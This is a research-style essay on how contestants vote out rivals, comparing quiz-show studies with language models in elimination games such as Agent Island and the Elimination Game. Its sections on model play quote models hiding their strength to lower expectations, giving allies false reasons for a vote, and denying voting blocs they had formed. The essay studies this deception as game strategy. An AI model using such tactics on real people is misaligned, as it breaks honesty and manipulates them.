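A contestant who prefers a weak opponent in the final can still do better by voting against the weak player now, as long as the preference is not too strong. From the French data, Février and Linnemer estimate that a weak player knows the answer 65% of the time and a strong one 77%. A single answer is therefore little evidence of who is strong, with r at 0.38 and w at 0.52. If weak players beat strong ones 14% of the time, G(r) is about 85% of G(w) for a weak player and 94% for a strong one, both above the 75% that the condition requires.

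But real contestants hear far more than one answer, since each of the remaining French players had faced about 20 questions by the last vote. With the same estimates, an opponent who got 17 of the 20 right has a 12% chance of being weak, and one who got 11 right has an 83% chance. For a weak player choosing between them, a final against the better opponent is worth only 43% as much as a final against the worse one, and the condition fails. It would still hold if weak players beat strong ones 40% of the time. The truthful equilibrium may therefore depend on voters ignoring much of what they have heard, as the French voters nearly did by judging one another only on the latest round.

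Février and Linnemer tested whether contestants were hiding what they knew by comparing the last round before a vote with the joint round that follows it. Once only two players remain, there are no more votes and the show triples the money they earn, so neither has a reason to give a wrong answer on purpose. The finalists' scores fell from 68% correct to about 55%, when they should have risen sharply if the players had been hiding their ability.

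This is good but not conclusive evidence against widespread hiding. The finalists had just survived a vote partly because they had done well in that round, so some decline was likely anyway. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy found that British questions grew harder as the show went on, which could also have masked an improvement. But Février and Linnemer also saw contestants use up precious seconds trying to remember answers and show disappointment when they failed, which would have taken elaborate acting if they were failing on purpose.

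Pogrebna and Blavatskyy point out that strong players have no reason to hide their ability by deliberately giving wrong answers when weak players are eliminated at least as often. Doing so would also shrink the prize. The argument for hiding strength therefore depends on opponents removing strong players, and it is stronger in games where looking weak carries no penalty.

### Retaliation and costly mistakes

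Contestants on The Weakest Link see who voted against them, and they often vote against those people in return. In the daily American show, Antonovics and colleagues found that contestants were 2.5 to 4 times as likely to vote against an opponent who had previously voted against them as against an otherwise similar opponent who had not. The effect was less consistent among men in the weekly show.

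Pogrebna and Blavatskyy counted how many times each opponent had previously voted against the voter. These past votes mattered in every round except the sixth. At the last vote, each one nearly doubled the odds that the voter would vote against that opponent, while the gap between the strongest and the weakest player changed the odds by only about half.

Both studies describe this as retaliation, but it could also be self-defence. Someone who has voted against you once may well do so again, which makes them a voting threat. Even at the last vote, when there are no later ballots to fear, returning the vote can be the safest choice because it can prevent a three-way tie. The data cannot distinguish revenge from self-defence. Part of the pattern could also come from pairs who disliked each other from the start.

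In the first five rounds, British contestants were also more likely to vote against a player who had failed to bank money and then lost it with a wrong answer, even after accounting for the player's overall rank. They rarely punished the opposite error of banking too early, which costs the team money less visibly. In the last two rounds, there was no clear sign that lost money affected their votes.

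In the third, fourth and fifth rounds, British contestants were also somewhat more likely to vote against players who stood farther away. Distance does not affect anyone's chance of winning, so either it is easier to vote against someone across the room than against a neighbour, or contestants had got to know their neighbours better.

### Gender as a cue

In the first round of the American show, women were more likely to vote against men than against women. In an example from Antonovics and colleagues, with three men and three women who have all performed equally well, a woman has a 23.3% chance of voting against each man and a 15.1% chance of voting against each of the other women. Men showed no such preference in that round.

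Antonovics and colleagues tested several explanations. Women had no reason to think men were worse players, since both sexes answered 67% of first-round questions correctly in the daily show. The women also didn't seem to have agreed on a target, since each woman's vote predicted the other women's votes no better than the men's votes did. This is one of the few direct tests for a voting bloc among human contestants, though it would miss an alliance between a man and a woman.

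Women's preference for playing with other women remained. It faded as the game went on, and sooner in the weekly show, where more money was at stake. That fits the idea that people indulge a preference less when it costs them more, but a more direct test, using the amount of money already in the pot, gave mixed results. The British votes showed no consistent preference in either direction.

In *The Role of Strategy in Mixed-Gender Group Interactions*, Valenzuela and Raghubir argue instead that the voting is strategic. Contestants, they say, see women as weaker players and keep them in the game because they will be easier to beat in the final. Their data cover 660 votes in 20 American episodes from 2001. Three quarters of the finals were between a man and a woman, and women won 40% of those.

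The television evidence for this is weaker than the phrase suggests. Women made up 21 of the 40 finalists, counting the finals between two women, and 9 of the 20 winners, close to their half share of the contestants. The claim depends on women having answered fewer questions correctly in these episodes, so that fewer of them would be expected to reach the final. Valenzuela and Raghubir also report that when contestants spared the weakest player, that player was a woman 64% of the time. But women were the weakest player in 61% of all rounds, so the voters hardly favoured them.

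As the game went on, performing well protected men less and less from elimination, while the protection it gave women did not change in this way. This is the pattern one would expect if contestants were removing threats late in the game and regarded men as the bigger threats.

Starzykowska and Krawczyk, in *Ambivalent sexism in a competitive environment*, studied nominations on the Polish quiz show Ten to One. Whoever gave the last correct answer nominates the next person to answer, who loses a life if they answer incorrectly. A nomination can help knock out a rival, but unlike a vote, it gives the rival a chance to survive by answering correctly. Across 6,643 nominations in 117 episodes, contestants nominated women less often than men. The difference nearly disappeared for women with strong records, but there were few such women because only 13% of the contestants were female.

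The Polish contestants may have stopped protecting women who looked like serious competitors, or they may have resented women who did well. Starzykowska and Krawczyk prefer the second interpretation. Under either one, gender affected votes in combination with ability.

### Strategy or following the show's script

An early vote against the weakest player doesn't show whether a contestant is thinking strategically, because it both protects the prize and follows the host's instructions. Only later votes separate these two motives, and the show's influence on those votes is hard to dismiss.

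Before the vote, the host asks questions such as "Who is not up to the standard of the rest of you?" Février and Linnemer noticed that in France, when contestants voted out a better player instead, the host almost always asked some of them to explain their votes and reminded them that they would win less money. Someone who votes against the strongest player has to defend that choice in front of the player and a national audience. Levitt warns that the audience may discourage contestants from showing prejudice, but it could just as easily discourage a vote that looks unfair.

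The contestants are also an unusual group. They applied to be on a show they knew, and the producers chose among them. According to Antonovics and colleagues, the main requirement was to look good on television. Each contestant normally plays only once, so someone who regrets sparing the strongest player can't apply that lesson in another game. Experienced players might vote quite differently.

Editing is probably a smaller problem for these studies, because viewers see the answers and the votes. The broadcasts leave out any talk beforehand. British contestants meet for two hours before the show, but staff supervise the session to prevent secret agreements. Antonovics and colleagues assume that American contestants had opportunities to discuss strategy.

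Valenzuela and Raghubir also ran an experiment that removed most of these pressures. They showed 67 students at Berkeley parts of one episode and asked whom they would vote out in each round if they were playing. They told about half the students that the winner would take all the money, and the rest that the two finalists would split it equally. The students gave reasons for their choices.

| Students' choices | Winner takes all | Finalists share |
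|---|---|---|
| Voted someone out as a threat, second-to-last vote | 76% | 30% |
| Voted someone out as a threat, last vote | 94% | 45% |
| Chose a woman as the other finalist | 59% | 21% |

Only the prize rule differed between the groups, so the rule made students more likely to remove threats. The result for women is less certain, because everyone watched the same episode and may have reacted to the particular women in it. The students had no money at stake, no host to answer to and no need to guess how others would vote. People evidently understand why they should remove a strong opponent before a winner-takes-all final, but the experiment cannot show which of these missing pressures keeps television contestants from doing it.

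Economists have mostly studied quiz shows, where they can measure ability by counting correct answers. Survivor is closer to the games that language models play, because its contestants make alliances in private and then face a jury. Among the game-show studies of discrimination that Starzykowska and Krawczyk review, only Wall (2011) concerns Survivor. Wall found that contestants discriminated against women because of beliefs about women's ability rather than dislike of them.

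## Who counts as a threat to a language model

Language models in an elimination game judge one another mostly by conversation, since they have no quiz answers to count. They often call an opponent a "threat" when explaining a vote, but many of their objections are to how the opponent speaks. In Agent Island, the strongest model reached the final more often than it would have under random voting.

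### What models object to

In the Elimination Game, players give a short reason with every ballot. lechmazur published summaries of these reasons for some of the models, along with a long list of quotations from the games. Six objections recur in this material.

| Objection | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or generic speech | "Their statement was a bit generic" (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | Mostly style |
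| Wording that echoes another player's | "almost templated" (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | A secret alliance, or two models that write alike |
| Confusion about the game | "Your inability to track basic game state" (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | An unreliable ally, but a weak opponent |
| Visible partnership | "they're clearly a tight pair" (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | A voting threat |
| Strategic skill | "too strategically strong to face in the final rounds" (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | A voting threat, and perhaps a jury threat |
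| Appeal to the jury | "P2's jury appeal outweighs ours" (DeepSeek R1) | A jury threat |

lechmazur picked the quotations to entertain, and most come from conversations rather than ballots. They show the range of objections but not how common each one is.

A visible partnership is a real threat that grows as the game goes on. Two allies have two of the eight votes at the start, two of four when four players remain, and two of three at the last vote, enough to decide who leaves if they vote together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wanted to split up P1 and P8 because they "would likely choose each other over us in the final three".

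Jury appeal is just as real a threat, so DeepSeek R1 was right to urge an ally to vote P2 out at once. It is harder to judge whether strategic skill makes a player a threat. In lechmazur's summaries of four models that lost jury votes, the jurors found the loser too aggressive, opportunistic or self-serving. A skilled strategist may therefore be dangerous during the elimination votes but a good opponent to face in the final.

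A vague or confused player, such as one who wants to vote against someone who has already left, should be easy to beat in front of a jury. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had good reason to reject a confused player as an ally, since such an ally may vote for the wrong target, but voting that player out gives up an easy opponent. Some models still treated such players as threats. Gemini 2.0 Pro called P4 "dangerous" whether P4 was a bot or was sticking to a script to be clever.

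Models disagreed most about similar wording between players. Claude 3.5 Haiku treated it as suspicious. Gemini 2.0 Flash thought P5's resemblance to P3 made it "a potential follower rather than a leader". The variant of Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasons before answering noticed a partner copying its language and called this "smart of them". Players who coordinate in private sometimes use the same phrases, as PXBB and XTFR did in the Agent Island game described earlier. But language models also write alike without coordinating. Gemini 2.0 Pro complained that "Everyone is saying the same things" in the public statements, such as praise for adaptability and balance. If all eight players praise adaptability, the fact that two of them do is not evidence of an alliance.

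A vote against a dull speaker can still be strategic. DeepSeek R1 wrote that P1 and P5 might form a bloc but that "targeting them early risks retaliation", and suggested starting with quieter players. Some players who voted against GPT-4o mini likewise expected that doing so would not make them strong enemies. In the first round, when nobody has a record, a poor speech may also be the closest thing players have to a focal point like the weakest contestant on The Weakest Link.

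### Strong and weak models both look threatening

According to lechmazur's general summaries of why players voted out particular models, voters saw all five of the models covered as strategic or long-term threats. The five come from both ends of the ranking: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3rd of 24), DeepSeek R1 (5th), GPT-4o mini (17th), Qwen 2.5 Max (23rd) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (24th). If models used the word "threat" accurately, they would use it more for strong opponents than for weak ones.

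The reasons players gave also contradict each other. Some players voted against GPT-4o mini because it seemed isolated, and others because it seemed to be forming strong alliances. Mistral Small 3 talked a lot about open communication, which struck some opponents as a strategic threat and others as shallow. Players removed Amazon Nova Pro in the first round partly because it seemed unable to adapt, but they removed DeepSeek R1 partly because it seemed adaptable.

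One explanation is that the models will call almost anyone a threat. Another is that the ranking depends on how long a model survives, so a model that its opponents consider a threat may rank low because they keep voting it out. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ranked last, told one player, "Vote P6 or I vote you." It may have been a real voting threat in the rounds it played, and may have finished last because of it. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need a measure of strength that does not depend on votes.

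### The strongest player in Agent Island

The same problem affects the best-known evidence on whether models remove the strongest player. In Murphy's 999 games of Agent Island, GPT-5.5 was clearly the strongest model, winning 68 of its 152 games (45%). An average player in a seven-player game wins 14% of the time.

GPT-5.5 had to reach the final to win, so it survived all five votes in at least 45% of games. If eliminations were random, a player would reach the two-player final in two of every seven games, or 29%. A gap this large over 152 games is very unlikely to be luck. The other players therefore removed GPT-5.5 less often than they would have by voting at random.

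GPT-5.5 reached the final in at least 45% of its games, and in about 60% if it won three quarters of its finals. The argument doesn't extend to second-place GPT-5.2. It won 31% of its 249 games, so if it won nearly every final it reached, it reached the final about as often as chance would predict.

So players in Agent Island did not reliably remove the strongest model. It doesn't follow that they weren't trying to.

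Players could not see which models they were playing against. Before the first vote, each player had heard one speech from each opponent and talked privately with only some of them, so a player trying to vote out the strongest opponent might have picked the wrong one. Strong players may also try to look weak. In one Elimination Game, Gemini 2.0 Pro publicly described itself as "a 'go with the flow' kind of player". In another message, it admitted to P2 that such a comment "was partly to lower expectations".

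GPT-5.5 may also have drawn many votes without being eliminated. With seven ballots, a player can receive two votes in a round, twice the average, and stay because someone else received three. It may also have persuaded players who had planned to vote against it to change their minds. The number of wins doesn't show whether either happened.

The argument is also partly circular. On a quiz show, knowing the answers and avoiding votes are separate abilities, so researchers can compare them. But Murphy's skill ratings are based entirely on who won, and a model can't win Agent Island without avoiding votes. A model that could persuade any jury but was always eliminated in the fourth round would have a low rating. GPT-5.5's top rating therefore already reflects its success at avoiding elimination, so the top-rated model is expected to have been eliminated rarely.

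### Why visible names would not solve the problem

Seeing each other's model names would tell players which opponent had the best reputation, but names can also affect votes for reasons unrelated to threats. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using a game called Exclusion. Between 9 and 25 players, drawn from up to five families of open-weight models, vote one another out until a set number remain. The whole group succeeds or fails together, so no player has reason to fear a strong one.

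In some games, labels showed the players which family everyone belonged to. The researchers grouped players by whose votes they tended to adopt after others had sent them their votes, then checked whether the groups matched the labels. The score was between 0.55 and 0.76 with true labels and never above 0.08 without labels, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The groups also mostly followed the labels when the researchers shuffled the names to make the labels false, or used arbitrary colours instead.

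The scores measure who voted with whom, so they do not show that players targeted other families. But they are a good reason to treat stories from games with visible names as anecdotes. If several models vote out a famous rival, one game cannot show whether they treated its ability as a threat or had divided into groups by name.

### What the Agent Island logs could show

Murphy published the logs of all 999 games. They record which model played under each code name, every private message and speech, the ballots with their reasons, and the eliminations. They also include a model's reasoning where its company reveals it. Murphy's analysis of votes covers only the final, but anyone could use the logs to count the ballots against each player in each round and compare the counts with the player's skill.

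A complete game has 25 ballots before the jury votes (7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3), for a total of almost 25,000, minus any the software could not read. That is about six times as many as Pogrebna and Blavatskyy had from The Weakest Link. For the last vote before the final, where the theory is clearest, there are about ten times as many ballots as they had.

If n players vote at random, each receives one vote per round on average, however many players remain, because each of its n − 1 opponents votes against it with probability 1/(n − 1). If the strongest player averages more than one vote, the others are targeting it, even if it usually survives.

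The conditional logit model that Antonovics and colleagues used for quiz contestants would allow a more careful test, with an opponent's skill in place of correct answers. The sign of the weight on skill would show whether stronger or weaker players attract more votes in a given round. The analysis should also account for promises between players and for earlier votes, since alliances may protect a strong player from votes.

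A measure of skill would have to come from somewhere other than Murphy's ratings. One option is the share of its finals that each model won, which measures how dangerous it is in front of a jury, but this would be unreliable for models that rarely reached the final. Another option is a model's results on unrelated benchmarks, but a model that is good at mathematics is not necessarily good at persuading jurors.

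If skill had no effect on the first vote, that would be only weak evidence against threat elimination, because players barely know one another and may have good reasons to spare a strong ally. By the fifth vote, they have had five rounds to judge their opponents, and they will face whoever they keep in the final. If skill still had no effect, or if stronger players received fewer ballots, it would be hard to argue that the models were removing threats.

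A rougher check on whether players target the strongest model needs only the list of players and winners. Murphy's rating formula gives each model a skill λ and sets its chance of winning at λ divided by the sum of all seven players' λ values. Under this formula, adding GPT-5.5 to a game should reduce everyone else's chances in the same proportion. But if players target the strongest model, GPT-5.5 should draw votes away from the next strongest. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, should do better relative to weaker models in games with GPT-5.5 than in games without it.

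### Battle Royale, where players know who is strongest

An older experiment avoids the problem of judging strength from speech. *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes Battle Royale among its eight games. Ten copies of the same model take turns shooting at one another until one is left. The players' chances of hitting their target range from 35% to 80% in steps of five points, and the least accurate player shoots first. A player may miss on purpose.

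The game extends the truel, a duel with three players. *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* describes a version in which a randomly chosen player shoots each time. If everyone aims at their most accurate opponent, both weaker players target the strongest. With accuracies of 80%, 70% and 65%, the most accurate player wins only about 21% of the time and the least accurate about 47%.

Huang and colleagues scored each model by how often its copies aimed at the most accurate opponent. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

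| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 (three versions) | 20 to 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93 |

A player shooting at random would pick the most accurate opponent one time in nine at the start and every time once only two players are left. If a game spends about the same number of turns at each group size, random shooting would score around 31. The weakest models in the table therefore did no better than chance, while the best models aimed at the most accurate opponent almost every time. Larger Llama models did better than smaller ones, although the 70B model's results varied widely between runs.

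The score does have a flaw, as an example from Huang and colleagues shows. Players 7, 8 and 10 remained in a game between copies of GPT-3.5, and player 7 used its turn to shoot at player 10. Huang and colleagues point out that player 7 should have missed on purpose and let player 8 deal with player 10.

If the players are numbered from least to most accurate, player 7 hits 65% of the time, player 8 70% and player 10 80%. If the other two always aim at their most accurate opponent, player 7 wins about 72% of the time by missing on purpose, because it will usually have the first shot at whoever survives. Shooting at player 10 instead lowers that to about 39%, because after a hit it is player 8's turn and player 7 is the only target left. Yet the score counts the shot at player 10 as correct. A high score shows that a model can identify the strongest opponent and tends to attack it, which is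 not always the best strategy.

Even so, Battle Royale shows that some models in 2024 could act on a known difference in strength. If much newer models fail to remove the strongest player in an elimination game, the more likely explanations are that they cannot identify that player, that they have reasons to spare it, or that it persuades them not to remove it.

### An early simulation of Survivor

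*Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate* describes an early elimination game for language models, which Thudium, Cimini and colleagues built at the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 played every character in a text version of Survivor, where characters could talk, explore a camp, a beach and a jungle, and search for a hidden idol. Each round ended with a secret vote, and in the main experiment six eliminated characters chose between two finalists.

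In one game, three characters remained: Akua, Marisol and Jamal. Their ballots had three different motives.

- Jamal voted against Marisol to break up her alliance with Akua, which he saw as a danger to his position. At this stage, the pair could have voted him out, so Marisol was a real voting threat.
- Marisol voted against Jamal because she did not want to break her alliance with Akua. She did not mention which of the two would be easier to beat.
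- Akua voted against Marisol, writing that her "subtle approach could make her a threat in the final round". This is the reasoning of a player removing a jury threat.

In another game, Akua voted out Eliana, an ally since the first round, for fear of losing to her in the final. This was also threat elimination, but Akua may have misjudged the other possible opponents. Alexandra, the other finalist, won easily because the jury preferred how actively she had discussed strategy and shared information.

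These are individual cases, but Thudium and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they gave three characters an outgoing, charismatic personality and three an aloof one. The charismatic characters won 82% of 17 games, when an even split would be 50%. On average they finished between second and third out of six, compared with fourth for the aloof characters. If players had removed the opponents most likely to charm a jury, the charismatic characters should have left early.

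Charisma may have protected the charismatic characters by winning them allies. They chose to talk three to four times as often as the aloof ones, and there were three of them to work together. When two charismatic characters faced four aloof ones, they won 7 of 21 games, the one-third expected by chance. Charisma did not clearly make anyone a target in either experiment, and it helped only in the one with three charismatic characters.

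The simulation also had a small sample, because each game cost about $350 to run. Thudium and colleagues describe the first-round vote as close to random. They also suspect that GPT-4 recognised the show, because characters quoted its slogan and mentioned challenges that the game did not have. When Akua wrote about a "threat in the final round", GPT-4 may have been repeating what fans of Survivor say rather than working out who would win. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of calculation, although the strategy could still be a good one.

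### Whether the stated reason decides the vote

A player may criticize a target in conversation to persuade other players or gain their trust. In the Elimination Game, DeepSeek R1 targeted P6 because of P6's partnership and told an ally that removing P6 would break up a bloc. It then planned to give P1 a different reason and "hint to P1 that P6's strategic precision makes them a threat". Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned to gain P7's trust by "emphasizing how P5's mirroring behavior shows lack of originality".

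The reasons given with secret ballots are less suspect in this respect, because other players do not see them. But a model may write them after it has chosen, and because language models produce text in order, an explanation that follows the vote cannot have influenced it. In the third round of the Agent Island game described earlier, four of the five ballots name the target first and then explain the choice. Only FDDZ compared several targets before naming one. The others may have reasoned out of sight before they answered, so the reasoning in some of Murphy's logs would be useful, though even reasoning that comes before a choice may leave out what caused it.

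A voter may also be following an ally. In the same round, ZJLW criticised the substance of QSZX's speech, but also mentioned its pact with XTFR and the aim of not splitting votes. A voter that is only joining its allies can easily justify its vote by calling the target's speech vague.

An experiment could test the players' stated reasons directly, because software can restore a game to an earlier moment and rerun the vote. A researcher could make the speech of a player accused of vagueness more specific, leave its plans and alliances unchanged, and repeat the vote many times. If the player received fewer votes, vagueness was a cause, but if nothing changed, the stated reason was probably an excuse. The researcher could also keep the speech and remove the player's alliance from the record. Del Giudice and colleagues applied the same principle by shuffling the labels, which let them attribute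 the groups to the labels without asking the players to explain themselves.

In the Werewolf experiments in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), each player first chooses its move in a fixed format, and the same model then puts the move into words. In an elimination game, this design would make it easier for a researcher to change the wording of a message while keeping the move, such as a proposal to vote against P5. If votes changed with the wording, the voters would be responding to style, even if they explained their votes in terms of threats.

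## Voting blocs among language models

Language models in elimination games often agree on a target within a single round, but it is much less clear how often the same players keep voting together across rounds. The best-documented bloc is a pair of players in one game of Agent Island, and nobody has yet counted blocs across many games.

### Telling a bloc from a coincidence

A voting bloc is a set of players who agree to vote against the same target each round and do so for several rounds. Players who vote alike without an agreement, or who agree and then split their votes, are not a bloc. Members of a bloc can agree on a target in advance or on a rule for choosing one, such as voting against whoever gives the vaguest speech.

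Other arrangements can produce similar ballots.

| Arrangement | What the players agree | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Non-vote pact | To spare each other | A promise, and fewer ballots against each other than chance would give |
| One-round joint vote | To vote against the same player this time | An agreement before the ballot, and matching ballots |
| Voting bloc | To share targets over several rounds | An agreement that lasts or that the players renew, and matching ballots in several rounds |
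| Accidental agreement | Nothing | Matching ballots with no agreement behind them |

Shared ballots are weak evidence of an agreement because they are common without one. If n players vote at random, a given pair chooses the same target with probability (n − 2)/(n − 1)², which is 14% with seven players and 25% with three. If the pair has a non-vote pact, meaning they agree not to vote against each other, and otherwise votes at random, the probability rises to 1/(n − 2), which is 20% with seven players and 50% with four. At the last vote, with three players left, it is 100% because both can only vote against the third player, so a non-vote pact produces the same ballots as a bloc.

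Real voters also hear the same speeches, which can lead them to vote the same way. If each player has a 60% chance of voting against an obviously poor speaker, two players will both do so 36% of the time without coordinating. British contestants on The Weakest Link often agreed on the weakest player in the first round without discussing their votes.

If two models agree not to vote for each other and keep the agreement, that is weak evidence of a voting bloc. In a seven-player game, a player voting at random would avoid any given opponent five times out of six.

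To identify a voting bloc, a researcher needs the players' messages as well as their ballots. The messages should contain an agreement made before the vote, and the players who made it should vote for the same target more often than players who heard the same speeches but made no agreement. The strongest evidence is a ballot that a player casts against its own preference because its partners have chosen someone else.

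### One game of Agent Island, ballot by ballot

The extracts Murphy published from one game are enough to reconstruct most of the ballots of its five main players. The log records the third-round ballots, and most of the others come from the players' later accounts.

| Round | XTFR | PXBB | ZJLW | QSZX | FDDZ | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WGWF | FDDZ | WGWF | HQKM | ? | WGWF |
| 2 | QSZX | QSZX | HQKM | HQKM | HQKM | HQKM |
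| 3 | QSZX | QSZX | QSZX | XTFR | ZJLW | QSZX |
| 4 | FDDZ | FDDZ | ? | – | ? | FDDZ |
| 5 | ZJLW | ZJLW | ? | – | – | ZJLW |

Before the first speeches, XTFR and ZJLW made a non-vote pact combined with a joint vote, both for that round only. ZJLW had asked for an alliance with a common target, but XTFR proposed only that they spare each other and vote against whoever spoke worst. ZJLW promised to compare notes after the speeches, but Agent Island has no private talk between the speeches and the ballot, so each had to apply the rule alone. Both voted against WGWF. PXBB, who was not part of the agreement, cast the only vote against FDDZ.

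In the second round, XTFR and PXBB both voted against QSZX, while ZJLW voted against HQKM. XTFR and ZJLW still did not vote against each other, but they no longer shared a target.

By the third round, XTFR had non-vote pacts, which the players called "guardrails", with ZJLW and PXBB. PXBB had similar agreements with FDDZ and QSZX. PXBB also told the whole group that it and XTFR had agreed to treat it as a warning sign if a player dwelt on who had disclosed which partnerships. Both had voted against QSZX in the previous round for that kind of talk, and QSZX had since privately asked PXBB about its other agreements. The warning sign therefore pointed to QSZX, without naming it, before QSZX had spoken.

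QSZX's speech accusing PXBB and XTFR of coordinating was exactly what the rule condemned, and ZJLW joined the two in voting QSZX out. ZJLW had leaned towards voting out QSZX rather than FDDZ and did not want to split votes with XTFR, so its vote probably did not match theirs by accident.

In their speeches just before this vote, all three had denied being a bloc. PXBB described its agreements as "not a voting bloc", XTFR said its own were "not hidden blocing", and ZJLW claimed to build agreement "without locking blocs". They may have meant that nobody had fixed a target in advance. But if two players agree beforehand on a rule that fits only one opponent, the effect on the ballots is much the same as if they had named that opponent.

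QSZX and FDDZ had their own pact not to vote against each other, which had held since the first round. Both voted against HQKM in the second round, but in the third QSZX voted against XTFR and FDDZ against ZJLW. The pact protected each from the other's vote but did not give them a common target. Even if ZJLW had voted against FDDZ, the two votes from XTFR and PXBB would have been enough to remove QSZX.

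In the fourth round, FDDZ took up the accusation and argued that speeches with nearly the same structure were a sign of a bloc. XTFR and PXBB voted against FDDZ, and PXBB later gave FDDZ's argument as its reason. Each of the two players who had accused the group of coordinating left the game in the round it made the accusation public.

With three players left, XTFR had ties to both of the others and had to vote against one of them. It joined PXBB in voting against ZJLW, its first ally. In their final speeches to the jury, XTFR and PXBB each listed their votes in order as proof of independent judgment, but the two lists differ only in the first round.

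### How strong the case for this bloc is

XTFR and PXBB voted for the same target in four consecutive rounds. If all players had voted at random, two given players would do this about once in 600 games. If the two had agreed not to vote for each other and otherwise voted at random, it would happen once in 24 games, so the match would be less remarkable. Players who vote together are also more likely to reach the final together, so two finalists are more likely than a random pair to have shared targets.

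This is a convincing bloc because PXBB stated publicly that it and XTFR had agreed on a rule for choosing targets. The published messages show that agreement only in the third round. In the second and fourth rounds, the two voted the same way and gave similar reasons, which could mean that they were following a shared rule or that they independently objected to the same kind of speech.

ZJLW's membership in the bloc is more doubtful. Only one of its known ballots, in the third round, matches those of both XTFR and PXBB. XTFR and PXBB are better described as a pair that voted together for most of the game, with ZJLW helping them when it suited all three.

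FDDZ overstated the group's unity. In explaining its third-round ballot, it wrote that XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW had cast the three votes against QSZX in the previous round. The third vote actually came from HQKM, not ZJLW. QSZX and HQKM had tied with three votes each, and HQKM could not vote against itself. Since XTFR and PXBB had voted against QSZX, the three votes against HQKM must have come from ZJLW, QSZX and FDDZ.

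ZJLW's ballot had kept QSZX in the game. If ZJLW had voted with XTFR and PXBB, QSZX would have been eliminated by four votes to two instead of surviving a tie. FDDZ could have worked this out from its own ballot and the others' speeches, but it voted against ZJLW to protect QSZX.

Players in the Elimination Game often accuse others of working together, judging by the quotations that lechmazur selected. DeepSeek R1 asked the others to keep it in the game as a counterweight to two rival pairs, P2 with P6 and P8 with P5. The reasoning variant of Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that P7 seemed to be working with P2 because the two kept pairing up for private chats. Frequent private chats are better evidence of an alliance than similar wording, but two players may also talk often because one keeps trying and failing to recruit the other.

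Players' claims about their own alliances are not much more reliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to tell one player, "P1 and I have our alliance, but you're not part of it". In another game, P3 claimed to be allied with three different players. Counting every claimed alliance would produce many more blocs than the players would recognise.

### How often players follow a call to vote someone out

He and colleagues studied public calls for a joint vote, which are easier to count than private alliances. They used a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to mark which of 4,769 speeches from SocialGym's Survivor and Dead Last games called on the other players to vote out a named player.

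After a model called for votes against a player, 65% of the other players' ballots went to that player. Random voting would give 24%, since a voter has five possible targets when six players remain and three when four remain. GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the ten models, was also the most persuasive. After its first call against a player, 74% of the others' ballots went to that player, who was eliminated 69% of the time, compared with 17% to 25% for a player picked at random in a round of Survivor.

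These figures show that players usually vote for someone whom another player has publicly named, but not how much the call influenced the vote. A speaker may name a player whom the others were already likely to vote out. Strong models seem to take this into account, since they tend to switch to another player's call when their own loses support. GPT-5-mini's high rate could therefore reflect skill at persuading the others, predicting the vote, or both.

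Popular targets may also raise the average success rate of calls. Suppose three players call for a vote against Ann, one calls for a vote against Ben, and everyone else votes against Ann. If each call counts separately, three of the four calls succeeded, even though the group made only one decision and two of the three calls against Ann may have had no effect.

Some followers may be repeating what they have just heard. *Social Gym and SPARTAN* (2026), an earlier draft of the SocialGym paper, reports that the small model Qwen2.5-3B frequently paraphrased the previous speaker instead of making its own argument. Such a model could back a call without judging the target or the caller. It would be an unreliable ally, because it would back the next speaker's call just as easily.

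Replaying a discussion with the call removed, or with a different name in it, could separate these explanations. If the ballots followed the changed name, the call influenced the vote. Moving the call earlier in the discussion would show whether players favour whoever spoke last.

### Survivor without discussion

He and colleagues replayed 90 games of Survivor with the same models in the same seats but no discussion before the votes. They compared ballots rather than winners because the winner of a given line-up changed 73% of the time even between two games with discussion.

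The share of ballots that named the player who left in that round was 78% with discussion, 62% without discussion, and 55% under random voting.

The random figure is so high because the player who leaves is, by definition, the one with the most votes. Take the round with four players. Each has three possible targets, so there are 3⁴ = 81 equally likely combinations of ballots. In 9 of them every player gets one vote, in 60 the highest total is two, and in 12 it is three. The player who leaves therefore receives an average of

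(9 × 1 + 60 × 2 + 12 × 3)/81 = 2.04 votes.

Nobody can vote against themselves, so only three ballots could have named that player, and 2.04 is already 68% of them. The same calculation for the other rounds gives a total that matches He and colleagues' simulated figure.

| Players left | Average votes against the player who leaves | Ballots that could name that player | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.37 | 5 | 47% |
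| 5 | 2.23 | 4 | 56% |
| 4 | 2.04 | 3 | 68% |
| All three rounds | 6.63 | 12 | 55% |

About 9.4 of the 12 ballots in a game named the eliminated player when the models could talk, compared with about 7.4 when they could not. Discussion therefore added about two ballots against that player per game, a large effect because it accounts for roughly 70% of the difference between random voting and voting with discussion.

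Even without talking, the models agreed slightly more often than random voters would. The seven-point gap is too large to be luck over 90 games. The players may have favored the same name or the same place in the list, or reacted similarly to earlier eliminations. This small gap is a direct measure of unplanned agreement.

Removing the discussion also removed the reasoning a model writes out before it votes. He and colleagues checked for this only in Werewolves, where they replaced the discussion with private reasoning. The werewolves won 56% of games with discussion, 73% without it and 69% with private reasoning, so most of the effect came from what players told one another. The same is probably true of Survivor, although players in Werewolves can share secret knowledge about who the werewolves are, and Survivor has no such secrets.

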